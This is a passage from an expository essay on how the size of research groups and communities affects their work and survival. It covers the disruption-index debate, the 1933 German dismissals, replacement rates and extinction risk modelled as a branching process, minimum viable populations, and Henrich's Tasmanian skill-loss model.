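A disruption score near 1 means that people cite the paper without citing the earlier work it built on. A score near −1 means that they almost always cite the two together, so the paper has developed an existing line of work. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most cited 5 per cent of papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the overall effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for the papers' content.

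Critics object that the index also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose that eight later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both, and 30 cite only its references. Its score is (8 − 2)/40, or 0.15. If the paper had also cited a popular article that one of those eight papers and 60 others cite, its score would be (7 − 3)/100, or 0.04, though the research is the same. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so their papers could get lower scores for this reason alone.

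*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) tested the objection on the journal PNAS, which published longer online-only articles alongside its ordinary ones. The longer articles had 39 per cent more references and disruption scores closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in average score. In a sample of 7.8 million articles, after allowing for references, citations and year of publication, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between papers with two authors and those with 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which Petersen and colleagues regard as noise.

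Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the five years of citations Petersen and colleagues had used were too few. Papers by small teams often take longer to attract attention. They reproduced the slight rise with five years of citations, but found a fall with ten years or more. The same reversal appeared when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty.

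In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (October 2026) took the more direct approach of randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, then recalculating the index. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It distinguished Nobel Prize-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the old index did.

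In the same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index classes almost everything important as disruptive. One of their examples is the 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation, in which very cold atoms behave as a single quantum object. Davis's team achieved it in sodium soon after another team achieved it in rubidium, and later papers usually cite both. The Davis paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that score negative on the old index, 106 score positive on the new one.

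The two sides even disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer. Huang and Xie find a steep fall up to about 30 references, at every team size, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend in 9.4 million journal articles. Someone outside the dispute should be able to check which finding is right. Lin and colleagues show that among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors are more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5 per cent. They don't report whether solo papers are still more likely to be among the most disruptive, the other half of the original claim.

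The answer would show what kind of work teams do, but not whether colleagues make a researcher better. Work that develops an existing idea can be excellent, as the Nobel Prize that followed the sodium experiment shows. And a solo author may have had a lot of help from colleagues in the same department.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, soon after the Nazis took power, the German government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, universities had dismissed 13.6 per cent of their physicists, 13.1 per cent of their chemists and 18.3 per cent of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those dismissed. Some departments lost several people, while others lost nobody.

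The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to measure how much colleagues matter. Officials selected people by ancestry and politics, so who left a department had nothing to do with how well the remaining members were working. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) used old university calendars to list the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. He then compared how the publications of those who stayed changed after 1933 in departments that had lost people and in departments that had not. Anything that affected all universities under the new regime should affect both groups equally.

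Waldinger found that neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues a department lost significantly affected the output of those who stayed. He also found no significant effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a theoretical physicist's department. The published article, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), reports that even very good scientists did not raise the productivity of their local colleagues.

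When an average researcher lost a co-author of average quality, their output did fall, by about 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, and by more if the co-author was better than average. Former co-authors who had written nothing with the dismissed person in the previous four years published as much as before. Mathematicians wrote too few papers together for Waldinger to test the effect on them.

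Losing a co-author inevitably reduces a researcher's output somewhat, because the joint papers stop. Waldinger therefore also counted only the papers that people wrote without the dismissed co-author. These also declined if the co-author had been a strong researcher, which suggests that people had lost ideas or advice they used in their other work. The percentages come from the 2008 working paper. A 2009 draft still covered co-authors, but the abstract of the 2012 article covers only local colleagues.

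The dismissals changed departments a great deal, which makes the lack of a local effect stronger evidence than it would be after a small change. But people who stayed may also have gained from the departures, for example through better access to equipment or money, and this could have hidden any harm from losing colleagues. An estimate that is not significantly different from zero is also compatible with a small effect. Waldinger expects local colleagues to matter even less today, because it is easier to work with people elsewhere and because researchers are now so specialised that they may be the only person in their department working on a topic.

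*Peer Effects in Academic Research*, a French study by Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, is evidence against Waldinger's finding. It used a national contest that determines where researchers work as another source of changes in who works with whom. It divided researchers by specialism, gender and age, and found that colleagues affect each other's work even when they don't write papers together. Men benefited a lot from other men, and the effect was half as large for every other combination of genders. If only a few people in a department influence any one researcher, a study that averages over the whole department could easily miss the effect. But Waldinger also looked within specialisms, so dividing researchers by specialism doesn't fully explain why the French study found an effect.

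### Students, departments and newcomers

PhD students appear to depend on their department far more than professors do. Another abstract from the work on the dismissals, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the quality of the local faculty was very important for how PhD students fared but had no effect on professors' productivity. Its explanation is that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university. The result is for the faculty as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of a student's own supervisor from that of lectures, seminars and other staff.

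*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the effect of the dismissals on departments with that of Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department eventually recovered. Losing an outstanding scientist did much more damage than losing an ordinary one, because outstanding scientists attract other good ones.

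Departments could do worse even though the people who stayed did not, as an invented example shows. In a department of ten, one star writes six papers a year and the other nine people write two each, for an average of 2.4. If the star leaves, the others still write two each, but the average drops to 2.0. If the star would also have attracted two more people who write four papers a year each, the department will be smaller and less productive than it could have been, and may stay so for decades.

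*German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, a later study by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compared the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. In the data on individual inventors, the increase appears to have come from new people entering these fields rather than from greater productivity among those already there.

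### When an eminent scientist dies

Dismissal by the Nazis is an unusual way to lose a colleague, so the results are worth checking against a more ordinary one. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors studied the deaths of prolific life scientists. According to Waldinger's summary of an early version of the study (Azoulay, Wang and Zivin, 2007), the co-authors of a scientist who died went on to publish less, and the decline was larger if the scientist had been more prolific. Publications fell no more for co-authors who worked in the same place as the scientist than for those who worked elsewhere.

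This matches the German evidence that working together made a difference and being in the same place did not add to it. The results differ on timing. In Germany only recent co-authors published less, but in the life sciences people who had worked with the scientist long before the death saw their output fall as much as recent co-authors did. If co-authors had mainly lost help with current projects, the recent ones should have suffered most. Earlier co-authors might still have relied on an eminent scientist for ideas, or for help in getting grants and papers accepted. Interest in the topic may also have faded once its leading figure had gone, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the help co-authors had received.

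*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent scientist died early, former collaborators published less in the scientist's field, but newcomers published more. The death therefore harmed collaborators without necessarily harming the field. Perhaps outsiders had been reluctant to compete with someone so dominant, or had struggled to get their ideas considered.

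Both studies concern famous scientists, who may have influenced others far more than most colleagues do, so the results don't show what a department would lose if an average member left. They also don't show that outsiders would replace members who left a small research community. A field with an eminent leader attracts attention, and many people elsewhere may be able to move into it. A community with six members and little outside interest may have no one ready to join.

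### What is left of the effect of size?

The dismissals allow a rough check of Kenna and Berche's model, in which each pair of colleagues adds to a group's quality. On the line fitted to the British scores in applied mathematics, quality per head is about 35 in a group of 12 and about 30 in a group of ten. If interaction between colleagues causes this difference, as the model holds, losing two people from a group of 12 should lower the quality of the others' work by about 14 per cent. German universities dismissed a similar share of their mathematicians, yet Waldinger found no significant fall in the output of those who stayed.

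The comparison is loose because British panels graded a selection of each researcher's work, while Waldinger relied on publications and citations in leading journals. Some German departments may also have been larger than the upper critical mass, in which case they would have lost very little under the model. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that contact between established researchers in the same department explains most of the rise in quality with size. The British staff numbers count only established researchers, not PhD students, who seem to benefit most from having good people nearby.

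A larger department could still produce better research for reasons the dismissals did not test, such as better equipment or more time free of teaching. A physics department that lost two professors, for instance, kept its laboratories and library. If equipment and time are the main advantages of size, small departments could gain some of these advantages by sharing equipment and courses, without anyone moving.

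The German evidence seems to strengthen the other explanation from the previous section, that good groups grow. Outstanding scientists attracted other good scientists, so departments that had them could grow and improve at the same time. If that explanation is right, a university that hired ten average researchers to match the size of more successful departments would not get the improvement it expected.

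Established researchers are harmed mainly by losing a current co-author, who may work in another department or country. Students are more vulnerable to losses in their own department, because the people around them teach them. When someone leaves a department of 40, most of the other members will never have written a paper with that person, and a student can often find another supervisor. In a research community of six people who share one set of methods, the person who leaves has probably written papers with most of the others and may have been the only one training students.

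## How many successors must a small community train to avoid dying out?

A research community lasts only if its supervisors leave successors. The replacement number, R, is the average number of people a supervisor trains who become supervisors in the same community. If R is 1, each generation of supervisors is on average as large as the one before. If R is 0.5, each generation is on average half as large, and a community with eight supervisors would have one left, on average, after three generations.

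R is the product of four numbers: how many people a supervisor trains, the share of them who stay in research, the share of those who stay in the specialty, and the share of those who become supervisors. Suppose a supervisor trains eight people and each share is a half. Four of the eight stay in research, two stay in the specialty and one becomes a supervisor, so R is 1. Because the shares are multiplied together, modest changes in each have a large combined effect. If each share were 40 per cent, R would be about 0.5, and if each were 60 per cent, it would be about 1.7.

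People who trained elsewhere don't count towards R, but they can keep a community going. Eight supervisors with an R of 0.75 leave six successors, and two newcomers from neighbouring specialties would make up the difference if they learned the methods well enough to teach them.

### How many students does a professor train?

The best-known estimate comes from engineering. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, calculated that an engineering professor in the United States graduates 7.8 PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of those graduates can take the professor's place, so academic posts absorb 12.8 per cent of them. The 7.8 figure is the academic version of the basic reproductive number in epidemiology, which is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect.

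In *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic explains how to estimate the number of PhDs a professor trains over a career. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 1,000 faculty members graduate some 500 PhDs a year, or half a PhD each, which makes ten each over an average career of 20 years. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got an average of 8.1 for engineering as a whole. The figure rose until 2014 and then stayed fairly steady.

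The 12.8 per cent is based on the number of posts available rather than on where graduates actually went. Reithmeier, O’Leary and colleagues (2019), in *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*, searched online for 10,886 people who had earned a PhD at Toronto between 2000 and 2015, and found that 26 per cent were tenure-track professors in 2016. The two figures don't conflict, because the Toronto figure covers all disciplines and counts posts anywhere. Some of these professors probably work at colleges that award no PhDs, where they may do good research but have no doctoral students to train.

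Neuroskeptic objects that the calculation treats every graduate as a candidate for a professorship, though many don't want one. Larson and colleagues mention that some people opt out but don't estimate how many. In a survey of 3,253 graduate students that Roy and colleagues cite, fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering graduates wanted one, about a quarter of that half could get it. That makes the job market look much less harsh, but there are still posts for only 12.8 per cent of all graduates. R is the same whether people leave by choice or for lack of a post, but the reason matters to anyone trying to raise R, because new posts help only if people want them.

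### Why a specialty can run short

A field can run out of people even with almost eight graduates for every professor. In a discipline with a fixed number of posts, R is 1 however many students its professors train, and R for a specialty within it can be lower.

Suppose five supervisors in an engineering specialty each graduate 7.8 PhDs, for a total of 39. If 12.8 per cent of these graduates become professors, there are five new professors. If half of those five take up other topics, R is 0.5 and the specialty halves in a generation. The other 34 graduates work outside academia, some of them unwillingly.

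Moves between topics do not change the size of the whole discipline, because one specialty's loss is another's gain, but they can shrink a single specialty. A department that loses a specialist may appoint someone from a different specialty, perhaps to cover a course or because another topic attracts more grants. A specialty's best students may also be the most likely to leave it. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, found that mentees often follow their mentors' career paths, but that exceptional ones frequently break away.

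The engineering data also show how hard it is to measure replacement in a narrow field. Environmental engineering had 17.3 graduates per professor, the highest figure of any branch. But some universities report environmental and civil engineers together, and the figure fell to 6.3 when Roy and colleagues combined the overlapping categories. They also could not tell how many professors had earned their PhDs outside engineering. Such boundary problems get worse for a specialty with a dozen members, which no official statistics list separately.

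### Do new entrants replace those who leave?

Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, used publication records to follow 3.5 million researchers in the United States. They treated a person's first paper as entry into research and the last as departure. Between 1990 and 2010, about 11 per cent of researchers left each year, and 1.26 people entered for each one who left. The growth rate is the share leaving, multiplied by the number of entrants per leaver minus one:

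growth = 0.11 × (1.26 − 1) = 0.029, or about 3 per cent a year.

Fields with different turnover grew at similar rates. In chemistry, 13 per cent of people left each year and 1.18 entered for each one who left, so the field grew by about 2 per cent a year. In the earth and space sciences, only 7 per cent left each year, but 1.48 entered for each one who left, so the field grew by about 3 per cent a year.

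Boothby's team call the ratio of entrants to leavers the replacement rate, but it counts everyone who publishes, so it is quite different from R. A specialty with three supervisors and 15 students, in which five people arrive and four leave each year, has 1.25 entrants per leaver and is growing. But if every student leaves after graduating, R is zero, and the specialty will end when the three supervisors retire.

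In the American data, half the researchers were within five years of their first paper, and people at this stage were the most likely to leave. Only about 35 per cent had been publishing for ten years or more. A specialty can look busy for decades even though most of its researchers stay only briefly. The true turnover was probably higher, because Boothby and colleagues left out anyone with only one paper. However, a last paper doesn't always end a research career, since many chemists go on to do research in industry, though they may no longer be available to train students.

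In the same data, the shares of junior and senior researchers hardly changed over the period, so the number of senior researchers must also have grown by about 3 per cent a year, or by a factor of about 1.8 over 20 years. If a generation lasts 20 years, R for American science as a whole may have been close to 1.8, minus an allowance for people who trained abroad. R could be that high only because the number of positions was growing. A specialty with a fixed number of positions can't keep R above 1 for long, even if it has excellent students.

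### Students from large and small labs

Where people train also affects whether they go on to supervise. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) combined publication records with a crowdsourced online family tree of academics to study 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each trainee, they counted the people the same mentor had trained up to five years before or after. They call this number the group size, but it covers one mentor's students and postdocs, so it is closer to the size of a lab. They compared trainees from the largest quarter of labs with those from the smallest quarter.

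A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person within 25 years of finishing, so the analysis stops with people who finished in 1995. Survival combines the share who stay in research and the share who come to supervise, two of the four numbers that make up R. It doesn't show whether trainees stayed in the specialty, because a chemist who trained students in another branch of chemistry would also count.

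Trainees from large labs were less likely to stay in academia than those from small labs, and by the 1990s the difference was 30 to 40 per cent. In physics in 1990, 61 per cent of trainees from small labs stayed, compared with 33 per cent from large ones, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. The version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion with more data. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports a sample of 1.5 million scientists and a difference of 38 to 48 per cent from the 1980s to 1995.

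These survival rates are far above 12.8 per cent. Training one person in 25 years, in any country, is much easier than getting a professorship in American engineering. Volunteers who build a family tree of academics are also probably more likely to add people who stayed in science than people who left. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing labs than for estimating R.

Among trainees who stayed in academia, those from large labs received more citations and trained more people themselves. In physics and chemistry, someone from a small lab was more likely to train at least one person, while someone from a large lab was more likely to train more than five. When Xing and colleagues included the trainees who dropped out, trainees from small labs trained more people on average in physics and neuroscience, but not in chemistry.

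They think that mentors with many trainees have too little time for each. In large labs, the trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while in small labs there was no noticeable difference. Trainees of very productive mentors were also less likely to survive. These results held when they compared trainees with similar early publication records and similarly productive mentors. But this comparison can't account for unrecorded differences, such as whether a student had ever wanted an academic career. If trainees bound for industry prefer large labs, those labs will have low survival rates even when the supervision is good.

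Suppose, though, that the difference really is due to supervision. At the physics rates, a supervisor who trains 12 people in a large lab leaves about four successors, while one who trains three in a small lab leaves about two. But if a community has only 12 students to train, four labs of three would produce about seven new supervisors, compared with about four from a single large lab. A very small community may not have four supervisors, however. NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen that hosted the study's lead author, is fairly large but divides its trainees among several mentors who are not too busy.

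### How much depends on luck

Even with an R above 1, a small community can die out through bad luck. One supervisor's best student goes to work for a bank, another's falls ill, and a third supervisor has no students in the years when posts are available. Such misfortunes average out among a hundred supervisors, but a community of three may suffer them all at once.

The usual way to calculate the risk of dying out is with a branching process, in which each supervisor leaves a random number of successors and each successor does the same. Francis Galton posed the problem in 1873 to find out how often surnames disappear because the men with those names have no sons. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard worked out the same mathematics again for neutrons, and it became part of the calculation of critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction.

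To get numbers from the model, we have to assume how successors are distributed among supervisors. The simplest choice is a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when each occurrence is random and independent of the others. If supervisors leave an average of R successors each, the probability that a supervisor leaves exactly k successors is e^(−R) × R^k / k!. When R is 1.2, 30 per cent of supervisors leave no successor, 36 per cent leave one, 22 per cent leave two and 12 per cent leave three or more.

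Let q be the probability that the line descending from one supervisor eventually dies out. A supervisor with k successors has k separate lines, and all of them die out with probability q^k. Averaging this over every possible value of k gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

The equation has q on both sides, but it can be solved by repeated substitution. With an R of 1.2, substituting q = 0 on the right gives 0.30. Substituting 0.30 gives 0.43, and substituting 0.43 gives 0.51. These are the probabilities that the line has died out within one, two and three generations. They keep rising, more and more slowly, towards 0.686.

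A community that starts with n supervisors dies out only if all n lines do, which has probability q^n. For eight supervisors with an R of 1.2, the probability is 0.686^8, or 4.9 per cent. With seven it would be 7.2 per cent, so eight is the smallest number that keeps the risk at or below 5 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other values of R.

| R | Probability that one supervisor's line dies out | Founders needed for a risk of 5% or less |
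|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.824 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 0.686 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.417 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 0.203 | 2 |

The founders in the table are supervisors, so the community must be larger. A community with eight supervisors would have about 23 members if 35 per cent of them were senior, as in American science, and all the senior members supervised.

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so the community is certain to die out eventually, though this may take a very long time. With an R of 1, one supervisor's line dies out within three generations with probability 0.626. The risk that every line dies out in that time is 0.626^3, or 25 per cent, for three founders, 10 per cent for five and 1 per cent for ten.

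| R | Risk within three generations, 3 founders | 5 founders | 10 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43% | 24% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |

If a generation lasts 20 years, three generations are 60 years, which is further ahead than any funder plans. On this calculation, a group of ten supervisors who just replace themselves has little risk of dying out by chance over that time, but a group of three has a substantial risk.

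Studying only the communities that survive can also give the misleading impression that small communities tend to grow. With an R of 1, the average number of supervisors across all communities, including those that have died out, never changes. So if communities start with three supervisors each and a quarter of them have died out by the third generation, the rest must have about four supervisors on average.

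### Uneven numbers of successors

The Poisson distribution may underestimate the risk of dying out in real communities, where a few supervisors often do most of the training. The next table compares three communities with the same R of 1.2. The same equation applies, with each community's probabilities in place of the Poisson ones.

| How many successors supervisors leave | Founders needed for a risk of 5% or less |
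|---|---|
| 10% leave none, 60% leave one, 30% leave two | 3 |
| Poisson distribution | 8 |
| 70% leave none, 30% leave four | 24 |

When only a few supervisors leave successors, a small community may easily have none of them in some generation and die out. This also favours small labs if Xing and colleagues are right about the effects of lab size, because people from large labs more often train either nobody or many people. A community could reduce its risk considerably, without training more people, by making sure that every supervisor has a student who intends to stay.

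### Losing everyone at once

All these figures assume that outcomes for different supervisors are independent. But members of a small community often share a funder and sometimes an employer. A common shock is an event that removes many members at once, such as the funder's withdrawal, and having more members does little to protect against it.

Suppose a community faces a 10 per cent chance in each generation of a shock that ends it. Its chance of getting through three generations without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, so its chance of survival can't be higher than that, whatever its size. With an R of 1, and with ordinary bad luck included, a community of three supervisors has a 55 per cent chance of lasting three generations, a community of ten has a 72 per cent chance, and a community of a thousand has a 73 per cent chance. If the community of ten halved its risk of a shock instead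 of growing, perhaps by finding a second funder, its chance would rise to 85 per cent.

The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and many shocks are not fatal. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* describes hiring after the recession of 2007 to 2009 in the United States. Of the anthropologists who finished doctorates between 2004 and 2009, 591 obtained faculty posts, compared with 304 of those who finished between 2010 and 2014. The first period is a year longer, so the average number per graduating year fell by about 38 per cent. Part of this fall arises because some of the later graduates had not yet had time to find a post. But a real fall of that size would reduce an R of 1.5 to 0.93 for every supervisor in the discipline at the same time.

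Dependence between supervisors can also make a community less likely to die out than the branching process predicts. If one supervisor retires without a successor, the department may appoint another supervisor's student. Colleagues who see their numbers dwindling can take on more students or persuade someone in a neighbouring specialty to join them.

A shortage of posts, by contrast, makes a community more likely to die out. The figures of 4, 8 and 16 founders assume that a community that does well early on can keep growing until bad luck is unlikely to wipe it out. A community limited to six posts can't do this, so it will eventually die out even with an R above 1.

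R may also depend on the community's size. A student choosing a topic might reasonably avoid one with two supervisors, no regular conference and hardly any jobs. If many students do this, R falls as the community shrinks, and below some size it drops under 1. Ecologists call the same problem in animals the Allee effect, and they call the size below which a population shrinks the Allee threshold. For a research community, such a threshold would be a true critical mass for survival. Larson and colleagues, Boothby and colleagues, and Xing and colleagues all used data on whole disciplines, so their results can't show whether one exists.

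### Minimum viable populations in conservation

Conservation biologists have argued for decades about how few animals or plants can keep a species going. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) traces the term "minimum viable population" to a 1981 paper by Shaffer. He defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, allowing for chance variation in births and deaths, environmental change, genetic problems and natural catastrophes. He admitted that both numbers were arbitrary, and later biologists have mostly used a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years. Both definitions specify a level of risk and a length of time, which statements about the critical mass of research groups usually lack.

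The best-known rule of thumb, the 50/500 rule, is older and concerns only genetics. A closed population loses a fraction 1/(2N_e) of its genetic variation each generation, where N_e is its effective size. In 1980 Franklin and Soulé proposed an effective size of 50 to protect a population from inbreeding in the short term. At that size, the loss is 1 per cent per generation. Franklin proposed 500 as enough to preserve a population's ability to evolve.

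Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argue that the old rule's minimum effective sizes of 50 and 500 are too low. They calculate that five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce the fitness of wild animals (their survival and reproduction) by 26 per cent. In theory, limiting the reduction to 10 per cent would take an effective size of 142. They recommend at least 100, and at least 1,000 for the long term. Franklin and two colleagues answered that the old rule was still valid. In reply, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) wrote that the evidence might justify more than doubling the numbers. The dispute continues, and a recent study of otters in England and Wales, *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, gives both pairs of numbers.

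These numbers can't apply to researchers, who don't inherit their skills through genes, but the idea of an effective size is more useful. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. It is usually only 10 to 20 per cent of the headcount, partly because some animals have many offspring and others have none. An effective size of 50 may therefore require 250 to 500 animals. A research community's headcount can be similarly misleading if only a few members train successors.

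A separate dispute is over whether a population of any species needs at least 5,000 adults, as Traill and colleagues concluded. They suggested allocating conservation money partly by how far a population falls short of that number. Flather and colleagues reexamined the data and found 52 species with more than one estimate of the minimum. The highest estimate for a species was typically 15 times the lowest, and estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259. Because estimates varied so much within a single species, they saw no basis for applying one number to all species.

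They also point out that a population's size may matter less than what is happening to it. The Puerto Rican parrot has had fewer than about 100 mature birds but has been increasing. The brush-tailed rock wallaby numbers at least 10,000 but is declining because of introduced predators and competitors. The passenger pigeon once numbered 3 to 5 billion and is now extinct.

Frankham and colleagues defend general rules on practical grounds. When land comes up for sale, conservationists have to decide quickly whether to buy it, usually without a proper study of the species that live there. They say that if scientists offer no rule, politicians and officials will decide without any science. Research funders could make much the same case for a rule about supervisors, since no funder will spend ten years measuring R before deciding on a grant.

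But a rule about numbers doesn't help much when something is making the numbers fall. Flather and colleagues think most extinctions happen because people fail to find and treat the cause of a decline, and less often because they wrongly believe a population is large enough. A research community with an R below 1 likewise needs to find out which of the four numbers is low. If graduates want to stay but can't find posts in the specialty, training more of them will achieve little. If they stay but never supervise, the community needs to give them students. Adding supervisors instead is expensive for what it achieves, because with an R of 0.5, doubling their number keeps the community going for only about one more generation.

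## Can a community survive and still lose its skills?

The best-known model of how a community can keep up its numbers and still lose a skill comes from anthropology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, wanted to explain why the people of prehistoric Tasmania seem to have lost several useful skills, although they survived on the island for thousands of years.

### Copying the best practitioner

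The model describes a population of N people who have the same skill to different degrees. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most end up worse than the person they copy, because they miss details or misunderstand what they see. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

Henrich describes the copying with two numbers. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the original. The second, β, measures how much the results vary from one learner to another. He assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Because of this tail, the average copy is better than the most common one by 0.577β, so it falls short of the original by α − 0.577β.

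In a population of N people, the best is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The learners therefore aim at a level β ln N above the old average and lose α − 0.577β in copying it. The change in average skill per generation is

change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The gain and the loss balance when the population is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Skill rises in populations larger than N* and falls in smaller ones.

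Suppose that β is 1 and α is 3, so the average copy loses 2.42. In a population of 20, the best person is 3.00 above the average, and skill rises by about 0.57 a generation. In a population of five, the best person is only 1.61 above the average, and skill falls by 0.81. The threshold is about 11 people. For a harder skill, with an α of 4, the threshold is about 31, so the population of 20 would lose 0.43 a generation at that skill while still improving at the easier one.

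| α/β | Chance that a copy is better than the original | People needed to keep the skill (N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 4 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 11 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 83 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 227 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1,674 |

Harder skills need far more people because good copies of them are rarer. Each time α/β rises by one, the chance that a copy is better than the original falls by nearly two-thirds, so the population needs about 2.7 times as many learners. A skill with a ratio of 6 therefore needs 20 times as many people as one with a ratio of 3.

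Variation among learners helps a community keep its skills, because when learners make different mistakes, one of them may do well enough to make up for the loss. A point that they all miss is lost to the next generation. With α at 4, raising β from 1 to 1.33 lowers the threshold from 31 people to 11.

Ten supervisors who exactly replace themselves have only a 1 per cent risk of dying out by chance within three generations, by the calculation in the previous section. If these ten are the only people with a certain skill, and the skill's ratio is 4, their average skill falls by 1.12 a generation. After three generations the community still has ten supervisors, but the best of them is less skilled than the average supervisor was at the start.

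### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the islanders had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians once had skills they later lost. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanish from the record. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that the islanders refused fish with disgust. Over the same period, the Tasmanians' stone tools gradually improved.

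Henrich argues that isolation left too few people to learn from. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He estimates that about 800 of them took part in learning any one skill, after excluding children, older people and one sex, since men and women did different work. By his formula, a pool of 800 can keep skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3. Skills below that limit, such as making stone tools, could improve while harder crafts declined. The model also explains why the crafts never returned. Someone may reinvent a good fishing spear, but if the next generation copies it badly, the skill soon disappears again.

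Other archaeologists have suggested that the islanders gave up these tools because they no longer needed them in Tasmania's cool maritime climate. Henrich responds by comparing the islanders with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate and had bows, fishing nets, sewn capes and bark canoes. The Fuegians also kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the facts. They say that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make and should have been lost first according to the model. Henrich himself says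 that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, and mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, his answer to Henrich's defence of the Tasmanian case, the anthropologist Dwight Read objects more broadly that models linking population size to complex tools contradict the data on hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

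The evidence linking larger populations to more complex tools is better for farmers than for hunter-gatherers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, several surveys have found that environmental risk predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does.

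Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They say that three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, and that another contains no test. Their main objection is that the studies count the people in a group instead of the people who share knowledge. A band of 100 that regularly meets its neighbours may have several hundred people to learn from. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Unless someone measures the contact between groups, the theory's defenders can attribute any contrary result to uncounted contact.

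In their reply, they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. They suggest judging the bone tools as part of a larger set of skills, and Henrich had proposed that people used some of the tools to make warm clothing. But they don't explain why the islanders kept crafts that were harder than making bone points. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model, though the model could still be right about other places.

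### Do people really copy the best?

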